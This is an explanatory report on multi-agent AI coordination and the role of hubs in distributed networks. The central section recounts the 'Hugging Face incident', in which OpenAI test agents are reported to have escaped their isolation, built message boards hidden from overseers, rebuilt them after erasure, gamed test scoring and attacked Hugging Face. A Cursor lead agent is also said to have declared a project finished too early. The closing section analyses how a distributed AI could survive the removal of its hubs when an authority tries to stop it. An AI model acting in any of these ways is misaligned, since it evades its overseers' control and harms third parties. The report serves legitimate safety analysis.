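Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned jobs centralised, but these teams had no coordinator. The researchers had set up the tasks and already had a list of which parts depended on which. A real coordinator would have to work this out during the project, which would take time and tokens, and might get it wrong. So the experiment shows the value of a good plan more than the value of a hub. Every agent can carry its own copy of a plan, and the team needs further coordination only when the plan has to change, such as when an agent fails or a job is much bigger than expected.

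### Arrangements between the two extremes

Many real teams mix central planning with freedom for the agents. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 arrangements of the same five agents, all running on the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

At one extreme, a centralised program received the whole question, made a plan, chose agents to carry it out and reviewed their work. At the other, a decentralised program passed the question to an agent, which could answer it, split it or forward it to another agent. In the intermediate arrangements, a coordinator split the question into pieces, sent each piece to either the centralised or the decentralised program, and combined the answers. The researchers varied the probability that a piece went to one program or the other.

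| Test | Fully centralised | Fully decentralised | Best arrangement in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 22% | 95% | 89% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 62% | 48% | 67% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), after practice on BBH | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 71% | 64% | 85% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 56% | 55% | 73% |
| SMFR (another reasoning test) | 24% | 4% | 41% |

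An arrangement in between did best in five of the six cases. This doesn't show that mixing the two programs helped, because in one of the best arrangements all the pieces went to the decentralised program, and in another nearly all went to the centralised one. Peng and colleagues don't claim that mixing helped.

Splitting the question seems to have mattered more. When the centralised program received nearly all the work in small pieces instead of whole questions, its score rose from 22% to 75% on BBH and from 24% to 41% on SMFR, though it fell from 62% to 60% on AIME. The same change raised the decentralised program's score on SMFR from 4% to 34%. The two programs' scores differed by up to 74 percentage points with whole questions, but by no more than 13 with small pieces.

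A coordinator divided the question and combined the answers in all the intermediate arrangements, so these results are some evidence that a deciding hub is useful. But the hub's role was limited, because the agents decided how to work on each piece. The comparison also depends heavily on the two programs. A score of 22% on puzzles that the same agents could solve 95% of the time looks more like a defect in one program than a general weakness of coordinators.

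### Two large programming projects

These experiments used small teams and short tasks. Two companies have described much larger projects on their own websites. One tried working without coordinators before adding them, and the other used none. Neither company reported a controlled comparison, so the projects show what is possible but not which method is better.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a programming-tools company, used hundreds of agents to write a web browser. At first, all the agents were equals. They claimed jobs in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before editing so that only one could edit it at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three.

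Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still chose small, safe jobs, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

*Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, describes how Cursor next tried a version with a planner, a lead agent with workers under it, and a judge that decided when the work was finished. This solved many of the problems, but everyone had to wait for the slowest worker. In the version after that, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged all the work. It had too many duties, and it started to sleep at random, stop running agents, do jobs itself and declare the project finished too early.

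In the final version, a planner divides the project and can hand whole areas to other planners, which can divide them again. Each worker does one job on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested it. Workers don't communicate with each other. At its peak, the system saved about 1,000 changes to the code per hour, and it ran for a week without human help.

Cursor also tried sending all finished work through one agent that checked and merged it. With hundreds of workers, that agent became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. The final system still has many hubs that make decisions, but no single agent handles all the work. The best networks in Dodds and colleagues' study also keep a hierarchy without sending everything through the top.

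Slow links can't explain why Cursor needed planners, because all the agents in a run were on one large machine. The disk was the hardware that limited them. Hundreds of agents were compiling code (turning it into a program the machine can run), together reading and writing many gigabytes per second. That's more than the links between data centres in Douillard's experiment could carry. But agents on different machines could each compile their own copy, so this traffic wouldn't have to cross the network.

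Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked without a coordinator. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. It can compile Linux, a very large program.

The agents shared a Git repository, which stored the project's code and its history. To claim a job, an agent added a small file named after the job. If two agents claimed the same job, Git rejected the later claim and that agent had to choose another. The agents' changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually merge them without help.

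One likely reason claiming jobs worked here but failed at Cursor is that each job here had its own lock, so agents with different jobs didn't have to wait for each other. At Cursor, one lock covered the whole list. The two teams also used different models and had different goals, so other explanations are possible.

The work on the compiler was easy to divide at first, because there were hundreds of tests and each agent could pick a different failing one. This method failed when the agents began to compile Linux, which was effectively one giant test. All 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they achieved little more than one agent would have.

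Carlini solved the problem with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an existing compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. Different agents then ran into different bugs. Carlini also gave some agents permanent roles, such as removing duplicate code. So no agent coordinated the others, but the team relied on a person to divide the work when the agents couldn't.

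The project also illustrates how much more agents read than write. Its agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or 14 read for each one written. All the text they wrote in two weeks is about 560 MB, which a 60 Mbps connection could send in 75 seconds.

Neither product is as good as professional software. GCC produces faster programs than the compiler does, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, says the browser "fell far short of polished software". Neither project shows that its form of organisation can produce a finished product of this size.

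### Is a shared repository a hub?

Carlini's agents had no coordinator, but they all depended on one repository. It was a relay hub, because the agents received each other's changes through it, and a service hub, because it stored the code. It was also a deciding hub in a narrow sense, because Git determined which of two competing claims counted, though it did no planning.

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested a similarly simple hub in simulations of robot arms controlled by language models (*Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, 2026). Each arm chose its own action and sent a short standard report to a server, which used fixed rules to block conflicting actions. The arms succeeded about as often as when they discussed their plans in ordinary language, with over 70 times less communication. Some of that reduction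 must come from the short reports, which arms could also send to each other, so the simulations don't show how much the server contributed. They do show that a hub that makes decisions can be a simple program instead of a capable AI.

Bandwidth and latency would hardly limit where Carlini's repository could be. If its lines of code average 40 characters, the whole compiler takes up about 4 MB, which a 60 Mbps connection sends in half a second. The agents worked in nearly 2,000 sessions, and each agent started a new one about every 2.7 hours, so waiting 70 ms for a reply from across the Atlantic when claiming a job would make no noticeable difference.

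The team needed some way to store changes and settle claims, but it didn't have to depend on one particular machine for this. Each agent had its own copy of the code, so if the machine hosting the repository had failed, another could have replaced it, losing at most the latest changes. A small group of machines could also jointly maintain the list of claims, using a protocol such as Raft.

A repository can become a bottleneck if agents save changes fast enough. The Decoder reports that a newer Cursor system saved 1,000 changes per second, too many for Git, so Cursor built its own software to manage them. Even at that rate, distance would add little to the risk of conflicts, because other agents would save 70 changes during a 70 ms round trip, compared with 300,000 during a five-minute job.

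### Do stronger models need less coordination?

None of this evidence shows that teams of agents need a coordinator. Carlini's agents wrote a large program without one, and decentralised teams matched or beat centralised ones on several tasks in Kim and colleagues' study. The evidence supports the weaker claim that large projects with many connected parts are slower or more expensive without a coordinator to divide the work. Even this claim rests mainly on Cursor's experience and on small experiments, and bandwidth and latency between machines weren't why a coordinator helped in any of them.

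Stronger models can take over some of a coordinator's work. Cursor dropped the judge for a time because its agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end, and it could drop the merging agent because workers could resolve conflicts themselves. In Anthropic's compiler project, Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large project. Opus 4.6, working without a coordinating agent, produced one that could compile Linux, though it still needed Carlini's test.

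Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold suggests that stronger models will make some teams unnecessary. If a better model raises a single agent's success rate on a task from 30% to 60%, adding agents is less likely to help. But owners also give stronger models bigger tasks, on which a single agent may again be too slow or fail too often. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor said smarter models stay coherent for much longer, but that it still used a layer of software to organise hundreds of agents.

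Cursor kept its planners in the newer system too. According to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, the company used that system in 2026 to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, with the smartest models as planners and cheaper ones as workers. Cursor reasoned that only a few decisions in a large project need the best model. On web browsing, however, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers with a weak coordinator did better than weak workers with a strong one. The two findings are compatible if the hardest part of building a large program is dividing the work, while the hardest part of a search is finding the right page.

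Having several planners created a new problem, because two of them could unknowingly design the same part of the program in different ways. Cursor called this "split-brain design". To coordinate the planners, it had them record their decisions in shared documents instead of adding another layer of management.

Such records also make a planner easier to replace. If its plans and decisions are in the repository, another agent running the same model can read them and continue its work. Such a team may therefore work much better with a planner without having to depend on any particular one.

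## How did 1,200 agents coordinate in the Hugging Face incident?

Cursor and Anthropic decided in advance how their agents could communicate. In July 2026, a much larger group of about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal tests found a way to exchange messages and organised itself, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

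OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task in its own isolated environment. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many agents given them looked for another way to pass. All the agents could use one internal service for installing software, and some began to leave each other messages there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks these agents discussed came from a set of 198 that its models had never solved. Most of these agents therefore had the same problem and could use the same help.

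The fullest account of how the agents coordinated is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The team spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

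OpenAI chose the period this evidence covers, which ended on July 13, and could remove confidential details from the report. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, do most of the analysis. The model made errors and, METR warns, may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. METR also searched the transcripts for team structures but didn't have time to use most of the results. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of who led whom.

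### One board for most of the messages

The main message board, a relay hub, began late on July 8 when one agent asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' messages through the internal service, although nobody had chosen it as their centre. Other agents had started a different board about five hours before this one, and some used further channels, including services outside OpenAI. One likely reason agents favoured the main board is that a board becomes more useful as more agents read it, so newcomers do best to join the busiest one. A relay hub can therefore arise even when neither the network nor a designer requires it.

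METR sorted the messages mainly by their opening words. The table covers July 7 to 13 and leaves out files and automatic reports.

| Type of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 |

Only 6% of these messages were mainly about coordination, though this is probably an underestimate because agents could also phrase assignments as requests. Most of the rest shared information that other agents could use in any order. Under the CALM theorem, this kind of sharing needs no coordination.

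The board soon became too big to read. By the evening of July 9, the list of its top-level entries was already 14 MB, or about 3.5 million tokens, far more than a million-token context can hold. One agent therefore created a mailbox, a separate place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it spread. Mailboxes let the agents read less, and no coordinator had designed them. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of July 13.

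### How much data did the board carry?

The copy of the board that METR received had 1,200,597 entries, some from as late as July 19. At least 87% were fragments of files, because each entry had to be short and agents split a typical file into hundreds of pieces. The two fragments that METR prints are each about 210 characters long. If other entries are similar, the total is:

1.2 million entries × 210 bytes ≈ 250 MB

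A home connection with a 60 Mbps upload could send that in 34 seconds. Even if the agents had written all of it in five days, they would have averaged about 580 bytes per second. Two agents writing continuously at 100 tokens per second produce more than that. At 100 times the average rate, the board would still have received less than 0.5 Mbps. Each message also needs extra data for addressing and delivery, which could multiply these figures several times without changing the conclusion.

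Reading probably used much more bandwidth than writing, because many agents read the same entries. If 500 agents were active at once and each downloaded the 14 MB list every ten minutes, the service would have to send 7 GB every ten minutes, or about 93 Mbps. If all 1.2 million entries had been on one list, the same agents would have needed about 1.7 Gbps. Mailboxes reduce this traffic because an agent can download the list for its own mailbox instead of the whole board. A server in a data centre could handle either load, but a home connection could serve as the relay hub only if the agents read selectively.

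Latency would hardly have mattered. In one case, an agent announced a plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None did, so the agent went ahead. The other agents would have had almost as much time to object if they had been on another continent. They probably hadn't checked the board in time.

These calculations show that the board's traffic could have crossed ordinary long-distance links, but the agents didn't test this. OpenAI hosted the models that generated their text, the environments they worked in and the service they used as a board, so the agents depended on OpenAI's computing hubs however little data they sent each other. A group spread over many owners' machines would also have to find computers for its models and keep them running, which these agents didn't have to do.

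### What happened when OpenAI erased an earlier board?

Agents had built a board on the same service before. OpenAI traces the first message to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. By July 4, the agents were using the service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline the next day and on July 6 replaced it with a fresh installation, which erased all the messages.

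OpenAI allowed experiments to resume on July 7. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 that evening. By 17:00 the next day, some were exchanging messages again by a new method, and the main board started about six hours later. Erasing the old board had stopped the agents from communicating for only about a day after they restarted.

The new agents rebuilt so quickly because they still had a shared service to write to and a reason to ask for help. Their main model had also been in training while an earlier board existed, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI believes its models began to communicate this way because it had trained them to work in teams. If so, the tendency to build boards was in the model's parameters, so erasing messages couldn't remove it.

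But the loss of the messages was a side effect of OpenAI's repairs to the service after a security breach. The managers in charge of the response blocked some routes through the service and restricted what agents could request from it. They didn't know the board existed, so they had no reason to check whether agents could still leave each other messages. A deliberate attempt to stop the communication might have worked better.

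Erasing the board did destroy the information on it, so the agents that started on July 7 had to find each other again and repeat some of the earlier work. METR reports that another group found the second board after July 13, while it still existed, and adopted a technique that earlier agents had developed there. A board that survives lets new agents continue the work of agents that have stopped.

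On July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and it later removed the whole service from that environment. It also stopped the tests and soon shut down everything that used the main model. Because the agents could no longer run, this doesn't show whether removing the service alone would have stopped them from rebuilding the board.

### Who assigned the work?

About ten hours after the main board began, its founder received a message from a new agent with the same task. The new agent had a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes and left it to continue the research. The new agent soon concluded that too many agents were duplicating each other's work, and it began to assign jobs.

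METR estimates that the successor sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% at first to about 5% by July 11, as it did less and other coordinators did more. These figures are uncertain because they compare counts made by two different methods.

So even at first, about four-fifths of the assignments came from other agents. But agents that accepted the successor's assignments often delegated parts of them, which extended its influence beyond its own messages. In one project, the successor put three agents in charge at different times and told them to recruit others. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with the successor, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

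The successor was an important deciding hub, but only one of several. The arrangement resembled Cursor's final system of planners, but here nobody had appointed the coordinators and the other agents could ignore them.

Agents also changed direction without instructions. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed it on the board. Within hours, hundreds had joined the attack. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting to learn how their test was scored or get access to the scoring, and only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. METR didn't check these results closely. If they are roughly right, most of the agents joined because they had the same aim and had read the same news, so the relay hub provided much of the coordination that might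 otherwise have required a deciding hub.

Agents with the same information could all be wrong. They shared a false belief about how OpenAI would score their answers and spent days trying to solve a problem that didn't exist.

The agents needed more coordination when several of them used something that only one could safely change. They developed rules that let an agent own a file, ask others to wait or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate that had a copy announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back, thanked the teammate and agreed not to make changes itself.

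This resembles how Raft replaces a silent leader, but the agents had no guarantee like Raft's that there would be at most one leader per term. Their rules worked only if every agent read the board in time and chose to comply, and some didn't. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another kept blocking its job queue and had ignored requests to pause.

### Did the attack depend on its coordinators?

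METR's analysis identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. The founder's successor assigned some of the work but wasn't among them. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, and all eleven had stopped by early that day. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

This is what would happen if the attack depended on its coordinators, but there are other explanations. Many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, so activity would have fallen even if the coordinators had been unimportant. METR also points out that the attack hadn't produced the information the agents wanted, which gave those still active less reason to continue. On July 13, Hugging Face locked them out.

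METR doesn't know why so many runs ended together. The agents hadn't discussed many of them running out of budget at the same time, so METR suspects that something outside the agents' control shut them down.

A proper test would involve stopping eleven coordinators in one group and eleven randomly chosen agents in a similar group, then comparing how much work each group did afterwards. In the incident, the effect of losing the coordinators can't be separated from the effect of losing everyone else.

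Some evidence suggests that the agents could replace a coordinator. The founder handed over its work successfully, but it was still running and had time to send its notes. The coordinators that stopped on July 12 probably had no chance to send notes, but other agents could still read their earlier messages on the board. On July 13, another agent became an important coordinator of a different project that grew quickly that day. METR thinks, with less confidence, that the same agent also coordinated what was left of the attack.

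### Why did such short messages work?

The first message on the main board contained a request for ideas, the name of a task and two words about the problem. METR thought another agent would struggle to understand this without more explanation, but agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately.

METR suggests that they could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one model. Copies that reason alike can sometimes agree without communicating, and their similarity may have let these agents communicate in fewer words. Agents also invented the mailbox twice, separately, which suggests that they tended to think of the same solutions. But METR didn't compare them with a group of different models, and agents that had already read other messages on the board also had some context from those.

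Short messages help mainly by reducing how much agents have to read. If an agent can explain something in 50 tokens instead of 500, the others can follow ten times as many messages with the same effort. A group of similar agents may therefore be able to grow larger before it needs coordinators to summarise its messages.

### How did the agents know who had sent a message?

Any agent could post under any name. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted as another and set off an unintended action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Each added a signature that only it could produce and published a public key that any other agent could use to check the signature. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

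Signatures can show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was honest about its name when it published its key. To check the name, the other agents would have needed a service hub they all trusted to record which key belonged to which agent. The board had no such authority, so the agents had to trust whoever claimed a name first.

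## Why do networks built without a centre still keep central services?

Even when nodes exchange data directly, most peer-to-peer networks eventually add shared services, such as the registry of names that the agents in the Hugging Face incident lacked. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, claims that nobody can seize a network of millions of laptops, phones and servers the way they could seize a data centre. Even if that is true, the devices' owners still need to find each other, download the right model and get paid, and they may depend on a few services to do so.

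The table lists six such jobs and the main reason for using a hub for each.

| Job | Usual hub | Main reason for the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Finding other nodes | A server with a list of addresses | Convenience |
| Agreeing on the current version | A coordinator or a published record | Convenience among nodes that trust each other, otherwise trust |
| Storing shared files | Cloud storage | Convenience, and bandwidth where uploads are slow |
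| Checking contributions | A validator that tests them | Trust |
| Paying for work | A company or a shared ledger | Trust |
| Signing software updates | A few people with secret keys | Trust |

Latency isn't the main reason for any of these hubs, because a node can usually wait a few seconds for an address, a payment or a new version. Most of the hubs' jobs also need little bandwidth. A list of 10,000 addresses at 50 bytes each is 500 KB, which a 60 Mbps connection sends in less than a tenth of a second. File storage is the exception, because models and updates are large.

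### Who stored and checked the updates for Covenant-72B?

The company Covenant AI trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with a server containing eight B200 GPUs could join without permission, and that at least 70 participants took part. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, compressed their updates and uploaded them to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an internet services company. Each participant then downloaded the accepted updates and averaged them on its own machine, so the network needed no central server to calculate the average but still passed every update through Cloudflare.

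Bandwidth was one reason to use cloud storage. When nodes send data only to each other, every byte one node downloads must be uploaded by another. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, so nodes sending their updates directly to each other could have downloaded at most 110 Mbps on average. With cloud storage, each node uploads its update once and Cloudflare sends out the copies.

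Exchanging updates took 70 seconds per round, so the servers spent 94.5% of their time computing. If the exchange had taken 4.5 times as long without the storage service, they would still have spent 79% of their time computing. This hub made training faster, but the run could have worked without it.

(The reported speeds may be wrong. The software sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers, at 14 bits each, so an update was about 2 GB. Downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbps would take 10 minutes, not 70 seconds. The figures roughly fit if the speeds were really in megabytes per second, and the ratio between downloads and uploads would be the same.)

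Convenience was another reason for using a central service. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model that also used cloud storage. Participants didn't have to configure their firewalls to accept connections from strangers, and the storage service recorded when each update arrived, so late ones were easy to reject. Lidin and colleagues concede that the system was only as reliable as the cloud provider.

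A program called a validator chose which updates to apply to the model, up to 20 per round for Covenant-72B. It measured the model's errors on a small sample of text, applied one participant's update and measured the errors again. It also assigned each participant its own text to train on. If an update improved the model more on other text than on the assigned text, the validator gave it a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. The validator tested only some of the updates this way in each round, and kept a ranking of participants from one round to the next.

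A participant could ignore the validator's list and average different updates, but its copy of the model would then differ from the validator's. In the earlier run, the validator lowered the score of any participant whose copy was more than about three updates away from its own. The validator's copy was therefore the current version in practice, which made the validator a deciding hub as well as a service hub.

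Several validators could score participants in that system, and each had to stake its own money. But for simplicity, Lidin and colleagues let the validator with the largest stake supply both the list of accepted participants and the copy of the model for newcomers. They said later versions could decentralise these jobs too.

Both runs paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers copy and check so that no single bookkeeper can change it secretly. In the earlier run, payment rose with the square of the gap between a participant's score and the lowest score. One participant 10 points above the lowest score would earn as much as 100 participants each 1 point above it combined, which discouraged people from splitting their machines into many weak participants.

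Bittensor's ledger didn't prevent a dispute over who controlled the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026. Three people held the keys needed to approve upgrades to the network. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled this group and had suspended payments to Covenant AI's projects. Steeves responded to the departure but didn't address these allegations. Even if the allegations are false, the keys would give three people power over the network, however many computers kept copies of its ledger.

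### What does Psyche's coordinator do?

Psyche is a training network built by the company Nous Research. Its nodes send their updates directly to each other, and its coordinator is a program on the Solana blockchain, whose computers all run the program and check each other's results. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the coordinator has these jobs:

- It keeps the list of participants and waits until enough have joined.
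- It tells them when to download the model, train, save a copy or pause.
- It supplies random numbers that determine which data each node trains on and which nodes act as witnesses.
- It collects the witnesses' reports on whether the others have shared their results.
- It removes a node if enough others report that it has stopped responding.

Psyche's coordinator may sometimes remove a node that was only slow, but afterwards all the nodes work from the same list. This work doesn't require the coordinator to carry the updates, so bandwidth doesn't explain why Psyche has one.

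A network that puts its coordinator on a blockchain no longer depends on one machine, but it still depends on the blockchain. Solana stopped for about five hours in February 2024 because its computers, though in many places, ran the same faulty code.

Psyche has other hubs, some of them optional. A newcomer can download the model from Hugging Face or piece by piece from other participants. About 90% of connections between nodes are direct. The rest go through relays because some firewalls block direct connections.

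Checking the work is harder. Psyche does this by giving two nodes the same data and comparing their results, but honest nodes can get slightly different results because of rounding and small differences between their copies of the model. The test must tolerate these differences to avoid rejecting honest work, but too much tolerance would let an attacker change the model little by little. Nous Research calls a practical solution "an open problem". Lidin and colleagues report that Psyche's first large run avoided some of the risk by admitting only approved participants.

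A network can also give out work without a coordinator. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes a pipeline in which first-stage machines take batches from their assigned share of the data, and every machine chooses where to send its results.

### Why does CrowdGPT publish its starting model in one place?

CrowdGPT is a volunteer project that aims to train a small language model on its participants' computers. Its model card, *Crowd-v1*, directs participants to download the untrained starting model from Hugging Face. This hub is mainly a convenience, because the starting parameters are random numbers generated by a fixed procedure that anyone with the code should be able to run.

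Participants need to agree on which recipe is current, but the card is inconsistent about this. It gives the model's size as about 657 million parameters in one place and about 502 million in another. The listed dimensions, with a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, give the larger number. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give the smaller number, which matches the stated file sizes, so the smaller number and the file sizes are probably left over from an earlier version. Two participants who started from different versions couldn't average their models, because the models would have different numbers of parameters.

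CrowdGPT publishes a checksum for each file, so participants can detect a damaged download. But the checksums are in the same repository as the files. Someone who took over the repository could replace both, so participants still have to trust whoever controls it.

### What did older networks remove?

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system from 2001, originally relied on trackers, servers that listed which computers had each file. In 2005, developers added a distributed index. Every computer and every file gets a long random number, and the computers with numbers closest to a file's number store the addresses of people who have it. A search contacts computers with closer and closer numbers until it reaches them. If each step halves the remaining distance, a search among a million computers takes about 20 steps, or 2 seconds at 100 ms each, compared with 0.1 seconds for asking a tracker. The index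 also creates extra traffic, and anyone can join it to record searches or plant false addresses. Even with the index, a new computer needs the address of at least one member, which it often gets from a well-known server, and most people still find files through websites.

Tor hides who is communicating with whom by sending each connection through several volunteers' relays, usually three. No single relay has both the user's address and the destination, so users don't have to trust one company with both. But they need an honest list of relays, because an attacker who controlled the list could direct them to its own machines. Servers called directory authorities, about nine in recent years, therefore vote on the list every hour, and Tor's software comes with the keys to verify it. In early versions of Tor, an attacker who controlled a single directory server could mislead users who relied on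 it, but now an attacker would have to control a majority of the authorities. This system only works if the authorities can reach agreement. In January 2021, an overload prevented them from doing so for several hours, and many websites inside the Tor network became unreachable.

Bitcoin replaces a bank's record of payments with a shared ledger. Its miners compete for a reward by trying to add the next block of payments, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. This uses a huge amount of electricity and makes payments slow to confirm. Most miners have joined pools, which share out the rewards, because they want a steady income. A miner working alone with a millionth of the network's computing power would win about once in 19 years, but a pool can pay it a small amount every day. The pool's operator usually chooses which payments go into a block, so a few operators have a lot of influence.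 Miners can switch pools quickly, and many did in 2014 when one pool approached half of the network's computing power. Bandwidth doesn't explain why miners use these hubs, since the messages between miners and pools are tiny.

### Rented models and rented clouds

Many agents run on their owners' machines but rent a model through one company's interface. The model is a computing hub for all of them, and the company can decide who may use it. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf, a programming-tools company, said it had less than a week's notice and had to find capacity elsewhere.

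This dependence usually has more to do with business than with networks. Companies keep the parameters of their best models secret, and customers often find renting cheaper than buying GPUs. An owner can keep a second model ready as a replacement, although instructions written for one model may work less well with another. If the owner uses a model with public parameters, they no longer depend on one company's permission, but they still need a machine to run it.

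Services that look independent can also depend on the same data centres. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted thousands of companies' services for about 15 hours. Amazon traced the fault to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left an empty address record for a widely used database. Other programs then couldn't find the database, even though the network links to it still worked. Amazon restored the record within three hours, but dependent systems took much longer to recover.

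The outage also affected users of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs on thousands of computers around the world. Ethereum kept running, but many people lost access because their software connected to it through Infura, a company that relied on Amazon's cloud.

### Which of these hubs could better engineering remove?

Engineers can already remove hubs that exist for convenience. Nodes can keep a distributed index of addresses, as BitTorrent users do, and pass model files to each other, as Psyche's nodes can. A company can run its service in two cloud regions if it pays for the spare capacity and keeps the copies consistent.

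Checking and paying are harder to decentralise when the nodes belong to strangers. Suppose 20 nodes decide by majority vote which updates to accept. Someone who registers 21 more nodes can outvote all of them. To prevent this, a network has to tie votes to something that is hard to multiply. Bittensor's validators need money at stake and Bitcoin's miners need computing power, so people with more of either have more influence. Psyche's first large run admitted only approved participants, which gave the power to whoever approved them.

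In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues argue for networks that organise themselves without a coordinator. But they also propose a group of "super-nodes", with more resources than the rest, to stop anonymous participants from spreading false data. This group would be a service hub, even though it would consist of several machines.

A distributed AI whose machines all have one owner avoids much of this problem, because the owner doesn't have to pay the machines or catch them copying each other's work. It could do without most of what Covenant-72B's validator and payment system did. It would still need a record of the current version, and a way to reject forged updates if an outsider took over some of the machines. The system could depend on a group of five trustworthy nodes for both. They could keep the record with Raft, and each could hold part of a signing key,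 so that any three together could approve an update.

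## What would removing the hubs do to a distributed AI?

Suppose an authority wants to stop a distributed AI in which five nodes keep the records and approve updates, and every decision needs three of them. Removing three of the five would prevent new updates. But thousands of other nodes could keep working with the version they already have, and they might appoint new record-keepers. The effect of removing hubs depends on what the remaining nodes can do without them and how quickly they can replace them.

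Removing a hub can stop a system, slow it down or split it into groups that no longer work together. It can also leave the nodes working but without news of each other.

### Networks with a few highly connected nodes

Network theory gives one reason to expect hubs to be weak points. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. The first had links between random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had about the same number of links. The second grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. A node with 20 links was ten times as likely to gain another as a node with two. This process produces a scale-free network, in which most nodes have only a few links and a small number of hubs have many.

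The researchers then removed nodes and measured the average number of steps on the shortest route between any two that remained. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random didn't change this average, because nearly all the removed nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. Removing about 18%, again starting with the most connected, broke the network into small fragments. The random network broke up at about 28%, and the order of removal made little difference.

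(For random failures, 28% looks too low. By a standard formula, a random network with an average of k links per node keeps a large connected part until a fraction 1 − 1/k of its nodes has failed, which is 75% for four links. This doesn't affect the results for attacks on hubs.)

Real networks were even more fragile. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each a network belonging to one organisation, removing the 2.5% of nodes with the most links more than tripled the average route length. Removing about 3%, or fewer than 200 nodes, broke the network into disconnected pieces. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up in the same way when about 6.7% of the pages, again those with the most links, were removed.

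But none of these networks could repair itself. Albert and colleagues' scale-free network stopped gaining nodes and links once the removals began. The internet's operators would respond to the loss of a hub by connecting their networks in other ways. A distributed AI could respond faster, because one of its machines may need only another's address to connect to it, and can open the connection in less than a second.

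A network can stay connected and still be useless if a pipeline loses the only machine that holds one of its stages. If every machine holds a whole copy of the model, the machines can still do a lot of work after the network splits into disconnected parts.

### What happened when police took over Emotet's servers?

Botnets are better evidence than simulations because police have removed their hubs. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control without the owners' knowledge.

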